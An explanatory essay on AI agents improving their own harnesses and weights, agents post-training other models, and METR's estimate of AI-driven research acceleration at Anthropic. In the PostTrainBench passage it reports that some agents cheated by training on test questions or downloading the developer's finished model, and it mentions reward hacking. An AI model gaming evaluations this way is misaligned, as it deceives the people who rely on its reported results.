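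SICA had even less success outside coding. Robeyns and colleagues ran it on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and GPQA Diamond, which contains graduate-level science questions. The agent gave itself a symbolic calculator, several checkers and a procedure for systematic reasoning, but its score hardly changed. The whole system averaged 76% across the two benchmarks, while o3-mini, which it used as a sub-agent, scores 87% and 79% on its own at a high reasoning setting. In many runs the main agent passed the question to o3-mini. Robeyns and colleagues suspect that the added reasoning steps interrupted a model that had already learned to reason in training. The questions also involve no files to find or tests to run, so there was little for a harness to improve.

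A harness that suits one model can make another perform worse. Yu and colleagues evolved harnesses with Claude Opus 5.5 and then ran them with Gemini 3.8 Flash, which did worse in all four fields than it had with the unmodified starting harness. The gap was largest on office tasks, where Gemini scored 68.41 with the evolved harness and 73.89 with the unmodified one. A check that stops one model from finishing too early, for example, could keep a more careful model working on a task it has already finished.

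After ten more rounds of search with Gemini, the inherited office harness recovered to 73.42, and with the memory of past edits described in the last section it reached 84.75. Yu and colleagues also built one text-classification harness using feedback from three models at once. It averaged 75.24 across them, about the same as using a separately evolved harness for each model (75.20). Harnesses evolved with only one of the models averaged between 66.84 and 72.24 across all three, below the unmodified harness at 73.28.

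Their results across four generations of Gemini give the clearest comparison of harness gains with model gains. The scores are from Terminal-Bench 2.1 tasks that the searches did not use.

| Model | Unmodified harness | New search | Search with memory, continued from the previous model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17.8 | 21.4 | 22.4 (no previous model) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 70.2 | 73.3 | 76.8 |
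| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 87.2 | 88.9 | 90.5 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 89.7 | 95.6 | 94.8 |

No harness brought Gemini 2.5 Flash close to the 70.2 that its successor scored without any search. Between the last two models, however, a new search added more than the new model did (5.9 points versus 2.5) and removed more than half of the remaining failures. The benchmark is small, so differences of a few points are uncertain. But harness gains did not shrink steadily as the models improved, as they would have if better models simply needed less help.

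### Lost repairs and new tools

A harness can improve results partly by recovering work the model has already done. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents via Harness-Policy Optimization* (Wei, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives several examples. Its starting harness submitted nothing if the agent ran out of steps, even when the agent had already edited the right file. It also accepted empty patches, which happened when the agent created a new file and forgot to include it. The evolved harness warns the model before it reaches the step limit, rejects the first empty patch, and uses the changes in the repository if the submitted patch does not apply.

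Suppose a model writes a correct repair for 60% of tasks, but a tenth of those repairs never reach the evaluator, so the score is 54%. A harness that delivers every repair raises the score to 60%. After that, changes to delivery can't raise it further.

Repeated attempts go further. If one attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *k* independent attempts succeeds is

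$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

If each attempt has a *p* = 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 20 independent attempts succeeds is 88%. The harness still has to identify which attempt is right. If *p* is zero, more attempts won't help, so on this view a harness only draws out ability that the model already has.

The objection is that tools change *p* itself. A model that cannot reliably multiply two 30-digit numbers can write a program to do it. When Gödel Agent replaced its calls to a language model with an ordinary search program, it solved every Game of 24 puzzle. The whole agent had that ability, and a user has no reason to care which part supplied it.

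Hebbar, Manawat and colleagues (2026) give a good example in *SIA*, though they draw the opposite lesson from it. Their system had to read descriptions of Chinese criminal cases and choose among 191 charges. Changes to the harness alone raised accuracy from 13.5% to 50.0%. Most of the later work went into a small conventional classifier, which learns from the frequency of short character sequences. The language model's weights had not changed, but the harness now contained a second learned model. Hebbar and colleagues describe harness edits as mostly software hygiene that rarely adds knowledge of a field, but the classifier did add some.

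A frozen model is therefore limited by what it can build and then use correctly, which is a much looser limit than what it can do unaided. An agent that can write any program may have no fixed ceiling. But in a self-improving agent, the same frozen model has to think of the right tool every time. Writing good software for a hard problem also takes judgement about what to try, which was SICA's main difficulty.

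### Why weights cannot be edited like source code

An agent can find and rewrite the line of the calendar application that contains the leap-year rule, but a model that gets leap years wrong has no such line. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the model in the legal experiment, has more than 100 billion weights. Many of them contribute to any answer about February, and also to answers about other things. Researchers can link some behaviours to particular parts of a network, but not nearly well enough to make a model better at programming by editing its weights by hand.

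Developers change weights indirectly, through training. The training program runs the model on examples, measures its error *L*, and calculates how the error would change if each weight moved slightly. It then moves all the weights a small step in the direction that reduces the error:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta),$$

where η sets the size of the step. The developer chooses the examples, the measure of error and the step size, but not the resulting numbers.

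A coding task usually has many correct solutions, so developers often use *reinforcement learning*: the model attempts a task several times, tests score the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. In GRPO, the method that Wei and colleagues used, the influence of attempt *i* depends on how its score *y* compares with the group's:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{y_i-\bar{y}}{\sigma_y},$$

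where $\bar{y}$ is the group's average and $\sigma_y$ its standard deviation. If one attempt in four succeeds, it counts about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If all four fail, no attempt is better than average and the model learns nothing from the task. An agent therefore needs tasks that its model sometimes solves, and these change as the model improves.

Training for one skill can damage others. Wei and colleagues took Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open model with 35 billion weights, and trained it to imitate successful repairs by Claude Opus 4.8 in Python projects. Its score rose from 61.0% to 65.0% on SWE-bench Verified, which is all Python, but fell from 54.2% to 49.6% on a benchmark of other programming languages and from 58.3% to 49.1% on SWE-Bench Pro. The developer can go back to the old weights, but has no simple way to keep the gain and remove the damage, as a programmer often can by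 removing one bad function from a code update.

*Low-rank adaptation*, or LoRA, makes training cheaper. It leaves each large table of weights *W* as it is and trains two thin tables whose product is a correction:

$$W_{\text{new}} = W + BA.$$

With a rank of 32, the setting in the legal experiment, the correction to a 4,096 by 4,096 table has 262,144 numbers instead of 16.8 million. A developer can store the correction separately and switch it off, which makes rollback easy, but it is no more readable than the original weights.

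### What an agent would need to improve its model

To improve its model, an agent would first need access to the model's weights. An agent that runs on a commercial model normally uses it through the company's servers and cannot copy it or train it freely. Academic experiments therefore use open models, which are usually smaller than the best commercial ones.

The agent would also need data in the form of *training environments*, which are tasks that a program can score automatically. Wei and colleagues used 2,484 software tasks with runnable tests. People had collected these tasks, and the software that sets up each project, in several earlier research efforts. The agent would then need working training code, where a mistake may not cause a crash. For example, if the code accidentally trains the model on the error messages in a log as well as on the model's own commands, it will still finish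 but produce a worse model.

Most of the computing goes into attempts at tasks. In the experiment by Wei and colleagues, each round of training updated the weights 50 times, and each update needed at least 256 attempts, from which the program selected 128. Each round therefore needed at least 12,800 attempts. The first search for a better harness needed only 2,100, because it tested six candidates and the original on 300 tasks each. The training ran on eight B200 graphics processors.

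For a large model, the agent would also need small experiments that predict the results of large ones, because testing every idea at full size would take too much compute. These predictions can be wrong. For example, a larger step size may do better in a five-minute test because the model learns quickly at first, but then make a three-month run unstable. Finally, the agent needs a trustworthy evaluation. Chance, overfitting and reward hacking make this difficult, as earlier sections described, and the evaluation must also cover skills that the training was not meant to change.

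The cost of training varies enormously with the size of the model. A small training experiment can cost less than one of SICA's iterations, which cost roughly $470 each. *PostTrainBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that train models, allows ten hours on one H100 graphics processor. At an assumed rental price of $3 an hour, that comes to $30, not counting the agent's own model calls. By contrast, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2023 that training GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million, enough to pay for over 210,000 iterations of SICA. Testing 80 candidates, as the Darwin Gödel Machine did, would cost at least $8 billion if each one needed a training run of that size.

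### Faster training code

Making a training program faster is the part of this work closest to what coding agents already do. On Anthropic's training-code test, the speedup rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. The small model being trained reached the same point sooner but learned nothing extra.

A 52-fold speedup on a test program does not imply a similar speedup in training a laboratory's next model, because engineers have already spent years on the code for large training runs and the easy savings are gone. In *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind system, Gemini models propose changes to a program and automatic tests select the best. The system made one important operation in Gemini's training 23% faster on average, which cut the total training time by 1%.

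The difference between those two numbers is simple arithmetic. If an operation takes a fraction *f* of the total time and becomes *s* times as fast, the total falls by

$$f\left(1-\frac{1}{s}\right).$$

With *s* = 1.23 and a fall of 1%, *f* is about 5%, so even an infinitely fast version of that operation would have saved only about 5%.

Robeyns and colleagues point out that such results may speed up the training of AlphaEvolve's underlying model, which makes this a small self-improvement loop. People at Google still decided what to train and when, and a 1% saving would barely affect the next round.

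Andrej Karpathy's *autoresearch* (2026) lets an agent change what a small model learns as well as how fast. The agent edits a short training program, trains the model for five minutes on one graphics processor, and keeps the edit if the model gets better at predicting unseen text. Karpathy fixed the data, the time limit and the measure. After about two days, he combined some 20 of the agent's changes and applied them to a larger model. The training time needed to match GPT-2, a model from 2019, fell from 2.02 hours to 1.80. This is encouraging evidence that results from small experiments can carry over to slightly larger ones, though both models were tiny by present standards. The small model was never used as the agent, and, as Hebbar and colleagues note in their comparison of systems, the agent changed neither its own harness nor its own weights.

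### Agents that train other models

*Post-training* turns a *base model*, which has only learned to continue text, into one that follows instructions and solves problems. In *PostTrainBench*, an agent receives a small base model, a target benchmark and ten hours of computing time. The agent has to find data, write the training code, run it and decide what to try next.

In March 2026, the best agent's models averaged 23.2%, compared with 51.1% for the versions that the base models' own developers had released. Some agents cheated, for example by training on the test questions or by downloading the developer's finished model. *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports newer results for one base model, Qwen3-4B-Base, which has about 4 billion weights:

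| Who did the post-training | Average over seven benchmarks | Tool calls (BFCL) | Open-ended chat (ArenaHard) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (base model) | 4.52 | 0.00 | 0.42 |
| Agent with Grok 4.5 | 19.92 | 0.00 | 7.78 |
| Agent with Claude Opus 4.8 | 30.77 | 47.00 | 37.19 |
| Agent with GPT-5.6 Sol | 36.48 | 93.50 | 13.57 |
| The model's developer | 44.81 | 84.00 | 49.20 |

GPT-5.6 Sol closed nearly 80% of the gap between the base model and the official one, and beat the official model at tool calls. The agent had an advantage because it could train a separate model for each benchmark, while the developer had to make one model that does everything. But the agent had only ten hours on one processor, far less than developers have. The uneven scores suggest that agents do best where success has a clear format, such as a correctly written tool call, and worse where quality is harder to score.

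Other systems work with larger models or change more of the training process. *A-Evolve-Training* (2026) describes autonomous post-training of a Nemotron model with 30 billion weights, but it covers one kind of task and its only outside check is one public leaderboard. In *EvoTrainer* (2026), the agents can revise both the training and the diagnostics that guide it, which is the training equivalent of letting an agent edit its improver. For example, they can write a new analysis to find a problem that the average score doesn't show. On a software-engineering test labelled SWE-9B, EvoTrainer scored 4.39 points higher than a reinforcement-learning setup designed by people.

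In all of these experiments, a strong model trains a different and usually much weaker one. A Qwen model with 4 billion weights could not replace GPT-5.6 Sol as the trainer in the next round. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) addresses this gap by generating many post-training tasks and recording agents working on them, so that developers can train a model to be good at training models.

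*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) has a model help to train itself. The system, SEAL, gives a model with 7 billion weights a passage of text and asks it to write notes on what the passage implies. SEAL trains the model on those notes, then asks it questions about the passage without showing the passage again. It rewards the model for notes that lead to better answers, so the model gradually learns to write better training data. Accuracy was 33.5% after training on the passage alone, 39.7% with notes from the original model, and 47.0% after two rounds of learning to write them. The improved model wrote the next notes, but people had set the passages, the questions and the whole training procedure. When the researchers trained a model on one passage after another, it also forgot some of the earlier ones.

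### Changing weights and harness together

Changing both the harness and the model makes sense because each affects what the other needs. In *HELIX*, Fan and Huang (2026) propose a cycle of building harnesses for the current model, using the records of their runs to update the model, and then rebuilding the harnesses for the new model. Even a harness that performs worse than others can be useful. If the same model fixes a bug in one harness but fails to fix the same bug in another, the two records provide a good attempt and a bad one to compare.

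The 65 harnesses tested were made by recombining parts of four existing agents. The best covered 4.0% more tasks than Pi, one of the four. When a task counted as solved if any of the 65 solved it, coverage was up to 58.0% higher than Pi's. A user could get that benefit only by knowing in advance which harness to choose for each task, and much of it may come from the number of attempts. A task that Pi solves one time in 20 has a 96% chance of being solved at least once in 65 tries. The runs also produced 438 training records that could be used to update a model, but they are not evidence that the update would work.

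SIA updated a model as well as its harness. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrote the harness of gpt-oss-120b until progress stalled, then chose how to train the model with LoRA. On the legal task, training raised accuracy to 70.1%, from 50.0% with harness changes alone. The previous best was 45.0%. The system also produced a GPU program that ran in 1,017 microseconds instead of 1,161, and raised a score for cleaning up genetic data from 0.240 to 0.289. People supplied each task and its scoring program.

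The legal result is weaker than it looks because the final accuracy was not measured on unseen cases. During training, the model wrote classification programs, and its reward came from running them on the 913 test cases. Hebbar and colleagues conclude that training builds an intuition that no harness can supply, but they did not give a harness-only search the same extra computing. Claude also remained the improver, so training gpt-oss-120b could not make the next round of improvement any better.

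#### Harness-policy optimization

Wei and colleagues automated more of this loop. In their system, Self-HPO, the Qwen model studies its own failures and proposes six harnesses. The program keeps the best and trains the model inside it with reinforcement learning. The trained model then proposes harnesses for the second round, using the tasks it never solved during training. People set the tasks, the tests, the training method and the number of candidates.

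| What changed | SWE-bench Verified | Other languages | SWE-Bench Pro | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61.0% | 54.2% | 58.3% | 57.8% |
| Harness, proposed by Qwen | 65.2% | 54.3% | 60.7% | 60.1% |
| Weights | 67.5% | 56.3% | 61.8% | 61.9% |
| Both, harness proposed by Qwen | 69.5% | 59.7% | 65.2% | 64.8% |
| Harness, proposed by Opus 4.8 | 69.1% | 56.5% | 64.8% | 63.5% |
| Both, harness proposed by Opus 4.8 | 71.6% | 61.4% | 66.0% | 66.3% |

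Changing both the harness and the weights beat changing either one alone, on every benchmark and with either proposer. All the training tasks came from Python projects, so the gains on other languages are good evidence that the agent learned something general. Wei and colleagues also claim that the two changes reinforce each other. On SWE-bench Verified, the new harness alone added 3.5 points to the original model, the new weights alone added 3.4 in the original harness, and together they added 8.5. That is 1.6 points more than the sum of the separate gains, but the scores are averages of three runs, and variation between runs could explain a difference that small.

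A harness could plausibly help training, though, by turning some failures into successes, which would give the model more to learn from. In the last ten updates of Self-HPO, 6.5% of tasks produced no successes, compared with mostly 11% to 17% late in ordinary training.

The experiment also provides evidence on whether the agent gained ability or only reliability. With eight attempts at each task, the original agent solved 80.0% at least once and the final one 84.8%, or 24 more tasks. The original model could probably have solved some of these on a ninth or tenth attempt, but the gain is more than greater consistency on tasks it could already solve. On tasks that the original had failed all eight times, the final agent succeeded in 6.1% of attempts. On tasks that the original had always solved, its success rate fell by 2.2 points. Part of both changes would appear even if nothing had improved,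 since an agent will solve or fail some tasks all eight times by chance.

### Whether the trained model became a better improver

The experiments differ most in which model carries out the next round.

| Experiment | Who proposes changes | Model being trained | Does the trained model propose the next change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| autoresearch | A separate coding agent | A small text model | No |
| SEAL | The model itself | 7 billion weights | Yes, its own training notes |
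| PostTrainBench | Commercial models | Small open models, including Qwen3-4B | No |
| SIA | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | gpt-oss-120b | No |
| Self-HPO | The model itself | 35 billion weights | Yes, its next harness |

Self-HPO therefore offers the best evidence on recursion that includes the weights. Its score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 61.0% to 64.3% with the first harness, 67.8% after training, 68.6% with the second harness and 69.5% after more training. The first round added 6.8 points and the second 1.7. If later gains kept shrinking at that rate, the score would level off at about 70%. Two rounds are too few to establish a trend, but the gains show no sign of growing.

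There is also no clear evidence that training made Qwen better at designing harnesses. Its second harness, proposed after training, added 0.8 points. In the harness-only experiment, the untrained Qwen continued from the same first harness and added 0.9. However, the trained model had a harder job, because it was improving an agent that was already better, and it did better than the untrained model on the other two benchmarks. A conclusive test would require both models to propose harnesses for the same third agent.

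Wei and colleagues compared Qwen and Opus 4.8 in this way. With the rest of the combined system unchanged, the Qwen agent reached 71.6% when Opus was the proposer and 69.5% when Qwen was. In the harness-only searches, which also differed in method, Opus gained 5.7 points on average and Qwen gained 2.3. A much better model does seem to be a better improver. But Opus 4.8 came from a large company's training programme, and two rounds of training on eight processors did not bring Qwen close to its level.

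## How much of AI development the agents now do

Claude Opus 4.8, the better improver in that comparison, came out of a larger loop in which a laboratory's people and agents produce the next model. If each model speeds up work on the next, the laboratory could improve faster and faster even though no agent in it rewrites itself.

### One model generation

The laboratories disclose only parts of how they divide the work, so this is an approximate picture of one generation in late 2026.

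| Step | Who does it | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing what to research | People | Decide which ideas deserve computing power |
| Writing code for experiments | Mostly agents | Specify the task and review the result |
| Running small experiments and analysing them | Shared | Judge whether a result is convincing |
| Speeding up the training software | Mostly agents | Write the correctness checks |
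| Preparing data and training tasks | Shared | Decide what the model should learn |
| Starting the large training run | People | Commit the money and the processors |
| Post-training and testing | Shared | Set the standards the model has to meet |
| Release | People | Decide whether, when and to whom |

Suppose a researcher suspects that removing near-duplicate pages from the training data would help. An agent can write the filter, train two small models, and report that the one trained on filtered data did 1% better. The researcher then has to judge whether 1% is more than noise, whether the gain would hold for a model a thousand times larger, and whether to use the filter in the next large training run. It would be hard to say what fraction of the research the agent did, even though it wrote the code and ran the experiment.

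Anthropic's staff told METR, which assessed the company in autumn 2026, that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people and much less through fully autonomous contributions. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, summarised METR as concluding that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

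### Measures of the agents' share

Anthropic's best-known figure is that Claude wrote over 80% of the code merged into the company's main codebase in May 2026. Tom's Hardware points out that figures like this are self-reported and unaudited, and that Anthropic published them days after filing to go public. The percentage also doesn't show who had the idea, who reviewed the code or whether anyone needed it.

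In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Claude counts as leading when the work reaches the fourth level of Anthropic's automation scale, where people still supervise. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so the figure depends on how well Claude can judge its own contribution.

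Even an accurate figure for the share of projects that Claude leads would be hard to interpret. Suppose a laboratory's staff complete 100 projects a month. If Claude leads 26 of them instead, the staff get back about a quarter of their time. But suppose agents make minor projects take so little effort that the laboratory adds 35 it would not have attempted before. Claude then leads 35 projects out of 135, which is also 26%, but the original 100 are going no faster.

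Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's data, in which Claude leads the company's internal research by mid-2027 and plausibly does nearly all of it by the end of that year. This could be right, but a laboratory will normally hand over the easiest work first, so the early data are weak evidence about the hardest work.

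In *Research acceleration*, published in September, OpenAI said that by its own measurements it had built an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the system and set the research priorities. According to Help Net Security (2026), over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully still needed human intervention.

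That share counts only successful tasks. If agents attempted 100 such tasks and 60 succeeded, fewer than 30 would have succeeded without help. Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat, unlike the rapidly rising benchmark scores. A flat result makes the milestone weak evidence of acceleration but doesn't contradict it, because agents can be useful interns even if the latest model isn't a much better intern than the one before.

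### Why more code is not more progress

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers each merged about eight times as much code a day as in earlier years. Anthropic calls this figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

The two code figures are also hard to reconcile. An engineer who used to merge 100 lines a day would now merge 800. If Claude writes 80% of those, the engineer writes the other 160 by hand, which is more than before. Either Claude's share was well above 80%, or today's lines are not comparable with the old ones, perhaps because agents write wordier code or more tests and one-off scripts.

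Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, nevertheless thinks the eightfold rise tells us a good deal. If the new code is as good and as concise as the old, he argues, then every standard economic model he tried implies that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's output. To see how that could work, suppose output depends equally on code and on everything else, in the form

$$\text{output} \propto \sqrt{\text{code}} \times \sqrt{\text{other work}}.$$

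Eight times as much code with the same amount of other work then gives √8, or about 2.8, times the output. Kwa adds that others at METR disagree with him, and that Claude checked the mathematics but no second person did.

The assumption about quality is the weak point. A comment on Kwa's post considers the case where other work is a strict bottleneck, with each unit of useful code needing a fixed amount of thinking, reading and discussion. A researcher who used to spend half the day coding could then at most double their output of useful code, even if coding took no time. An eightfold rise would require coding to have filled at least seven eighths of the day. If it filled less, some of the extra code must be going into less important work, such as trying more product ideas, about the same proportion of which turn out to be good.

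#### What staff report

Surveys avoid the need to count lines of code, but people are poor judges of their own speed. In a May survey by METR (2026), participants reported a median speedup of three times and an increase in the value of their work of between 1.4 and 2 times. The two measures can differ because some of the extra work, such as additional charts, may not be useful to anyone.

Controlled experiments on how AI tools affect developers' speed have become difficult to run. An earlier METR study, using data from February to June 2025, found that AI tools made experienced open-source developers 20% slower (METR, 2026). That result applies to the tools it tested, which are now well over a year old. METR began a larger experiment with newer tools in August 2025, but more and more developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. The developers who benefit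 most from AI are presumably the most reluctant to work without it, so the remaining sample probably understates the benefit, and METR considers the new data unreliable.

Anthropic has also relied on staff surveys. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because the survey was small and its questions were crude. Anthropic also reported a fourfold productivity gain from Claude Mythos Preview. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that a literal fourfold gain would be as valuable to the company as having staff who, without AI, did everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking, and calls a gain of that size very unlikely.

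By October, employees with access to Anthropic's best internal model estimated they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That was twice what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. The estimates came from informal Slack polls. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated them as very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and an individual's productivity gain is not the same as the company's.

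### METR's look inside Anthropic

Measuring whether models are improving faster is a better approach than measuring how much work the agents do. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) tried to measure this acceleration using the company's private data.

Anthropic invited METR to carry out the assessment and supplied free tokens, but did not pay for the work. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the assessment took about two and a half full-time staff 11 weeks and included about 15 interviews. METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute, headcounts and internal analyses of the speed-up.

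The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have grown at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

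The estimate depends on which models it includes. An earlier figure, from a system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, was 1.7 times, and Infobae reports that METR's is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic has not released. Other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including every developer's models lowers the estimate to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR offers two explanations for that difference. The index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would exaggerate the later rise, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

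METR is confident that the acceleration was not simply the result of the company increasing its training compute faster than before. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the present acceleration, though other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. The 80% figure is a judgement by people who saw the data, and METR is very uncertain about it.

#### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it redacted more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was still allowed to publish its main conclusions, disclose the redactions and state which findings depended on redacted material. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argues that a full account of the causes would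 show others how to go faster.

Outsiders must therefore rely on the index, some summaries and METR's judgment. The index is probably the least persuasive of these, since it covers tasks that a program can check easily and METR based its view partly on data that outsiders cannot see. METR's independence adds some credibility, particularly since Mowshowitz notes that its team had not expected a substantial acceleration. But METR admits that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it.

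### Whether METR and Anthropic measure the same thing

Anthropic's statements sounded more cautious. In August its public risk report said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In September the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 found no sustained doubling of speed attributable to AI, though Mowshowitz gives the card's estimate as at least 1.5 times. In November METR's headline gave the speedup as "around twice".

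These numbers answer different questions. METR compares Anthropic's progress now with its progress in an earlier period, whatever the cause. Anthropic compares its research now with how fast the same research would go without AI, as Benzinga (2026) describes the August report. To get from the first to the second, we have to take out the causes other than AI. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra speed in METR's estimate, the part due to AI is

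$$1 + 0.8 \times (1.9-1) = 1.72,$$

which is below two. On this reading METR's result and Anthropic's are compatible.

Another correction raises the estimate, because Anthropic's researchers were already using AI during METR's earlier period. If it made them 1.2 times as fast then (a guess, for illustration), today's research is 1.2 × 1.72, or about 2.1 times as fast as it would be without AI. METR's confidence interval matters more than either correction, because it gives AI-driven factors from 1.4 to 2.4 before accounting for earlier use. The public evidence is not enough to tell whether AI has more than doubled the speed of Anthropic's research.

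A factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy treats a dramatic AI-driven acceleration as a warning threshold. METR read both the public and private versions of the August report, and the private one was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version's central estimate as just below two, with a note that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the report's leading indicators. Calling that "roughly two" would have been more informative than calling it "less than two".

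In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the company that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR says the public report "overall understates" the acceleration in AI development, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. McCandlish replied in November that many of METR's conclusions match his own, and promised that Anthropic would report within weeks on where it stands against its policy.

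#### How much of it is computing power

In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) disputes the 80% figure. METR ruled out faster growth in *training* compute, but a laboratory also needs processors for experiments. If agents let researchers test more ideas, the laboratory has a strong reason to buy more processors for those tests, and some of the acceleration is then due to the added processors.

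Tadepalli borrows a model from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, in which labour includes the work of both people and agents:

$$\text{software progress} \propto (\text{labour})^{0.55} \times (\text{R\&D compute})^{0.45}.$$

Doubling both labour and R&D compute doubles the rate of progress. Doubling labour alone multiplies it by 2<sup>0.55</sup>, or about 1.46, so the gain is less than half as large. Tadepalli concludes that AI accounts for less than 50% of Anthropic's acceleration, and that regulators who want to slow progress can do so through R&D compute.

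The argument is based on how many processors Anthropic had an incentive to buy, and there are no public figures for how many it actually bought. If the company bought them only because agents could use them, then the agents also indirectly caused the part of the acceleration that came from the processors. But agents cannot speed up research this way unless somebody pays for the processors.

The same model gives a rough check on the staff polls. If labour had become 12 times as productive, progress would be 12<sup>0.55</sup>, or about 3.9, times as fast even with no extra processors, which is above the top of METR's confidence interval. For progress to be 1.9 times as fast with compute unchanged, labour would need to be only about 3.2 times as productive.

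### The bottleneck argument

The arithmetic that reduced AlphaEvolve's 23% faster operation to a 1% saving in training time also applies to a laboratory's research. If agents speed up a fraction *f* of the work by a factor of *s* and the rest stays the same, the whole becomes faster by

$$\frac{1}{(1-f)+f/s}.$$

If agents make 80% of the work ten times faster, the whole job speeds up by a factor of 1/(0.2 + 0.08), or about 3.6. Infinitely fast agents would raise that only to 5, because the other 20% would still take just as long.

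Suppose a research project used to take 100 days, divided as in the first column.

| Part of the project | Before | Agents speed up the first row | Agents also review and choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code, managing runs, analysing data | 80 | 8 | 8 |
| Waiting for experiments to finish | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Review | 6 | 6 | 0.6 |
| Choosing the research question | 4 | 4 | 0.4 |
| Total days | 100 | 28 | 19 |
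| Overall speed-up | – | 3.6 times | 5.3 times |

Waiting for experiments took a tenth of the original project's time and takes more than a third of the faster project's. Agents can't shorten this wait just by doing more work. If they produce ten times as many ideas for the same processors, most of the ideas sit in a queue. If a training run takes three months on the available machines, agents have to wait that long for its final result. They can help indirectly by writing more efficient code, stopping hopeless runs early, or replacing some large experiments with small ones where the small ones are reliable.

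Review may take longer because there is more to read. If it took 12 days instead of 6, the project in the middle column would take 34 days and the speed-up would fall from 3.6 to 2.9. A laboratory could skip some of the review, but the maintainers in METR's study would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. An unnoticed error in a training program does more harm than one in a calendar application if it spoils a month of computing.

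Choosing the question takes the least time in the table, but the value of all the other work depends on it. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) tested this part of the job. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 received the research questions from two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. They did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same outcome.

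Two cases are too few to estimate a failure rate, and authors may judge rival answers to their own question harshly. Newer models may also do better. But these agents were given the question, and engineering alone still did not get them to an acceptable paper. In the table's terms, they completed the 80-day row, but somebody would still have had to redo the project.

#### Whether the bottlenecks will hold

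The usual reply is that the remaining 20% can be automated too. Agents can learn to review code and propose questions, as in the last column of the table, and each success raises the ceiling until only the experiments are left. METR saw no evidence that a bottleneck in algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data would stop further progress over the next 12 months. This is the best-informed opinion available, but METR is not confident in it because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment. The supporting analysis is also redacted.

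People who disagree about bottlenecks often disagree about how far one input can replace another. The formula above assumes that it can't, so 20% of the work stays at its old speed however much the rest speeds up. In the labour-and-compute model, more thinking can always make up for some missing experiments. For a tenfold increase, the two give similar overall speed-ups of about 3.6 and 3.5 times, but for a thousandfold increase the first gives 5 and the second 45. Today's speed-ups are too small to distinguish between them.

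For the loop to sustain itself, research also has to speed up by more than its difficulty grows. The same was true of the single agent, whose gains shrank although its skill kept rising. Suppose each new model makes research labour 1.5 times as productive, and each generation takes 1.3 times as much research as the last. With R&D compute fixed, research goes 1.5<sup>0.55</sup>, or 1.25 times, as fast. Each generation then takes about 4% longer than the last, so the loop gradually slows even though the agents keep getting better.

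If the laboratory also buys 20% more R&D compute for each generation, research goes about 1.36 times as fast and each generation takes about 4% less time than the one before. The agents are the same in both cases. METR's estimate compares one period with another, so it is evidence that research at Anthropic has sped up, but it can't show which of the two cases applies there.
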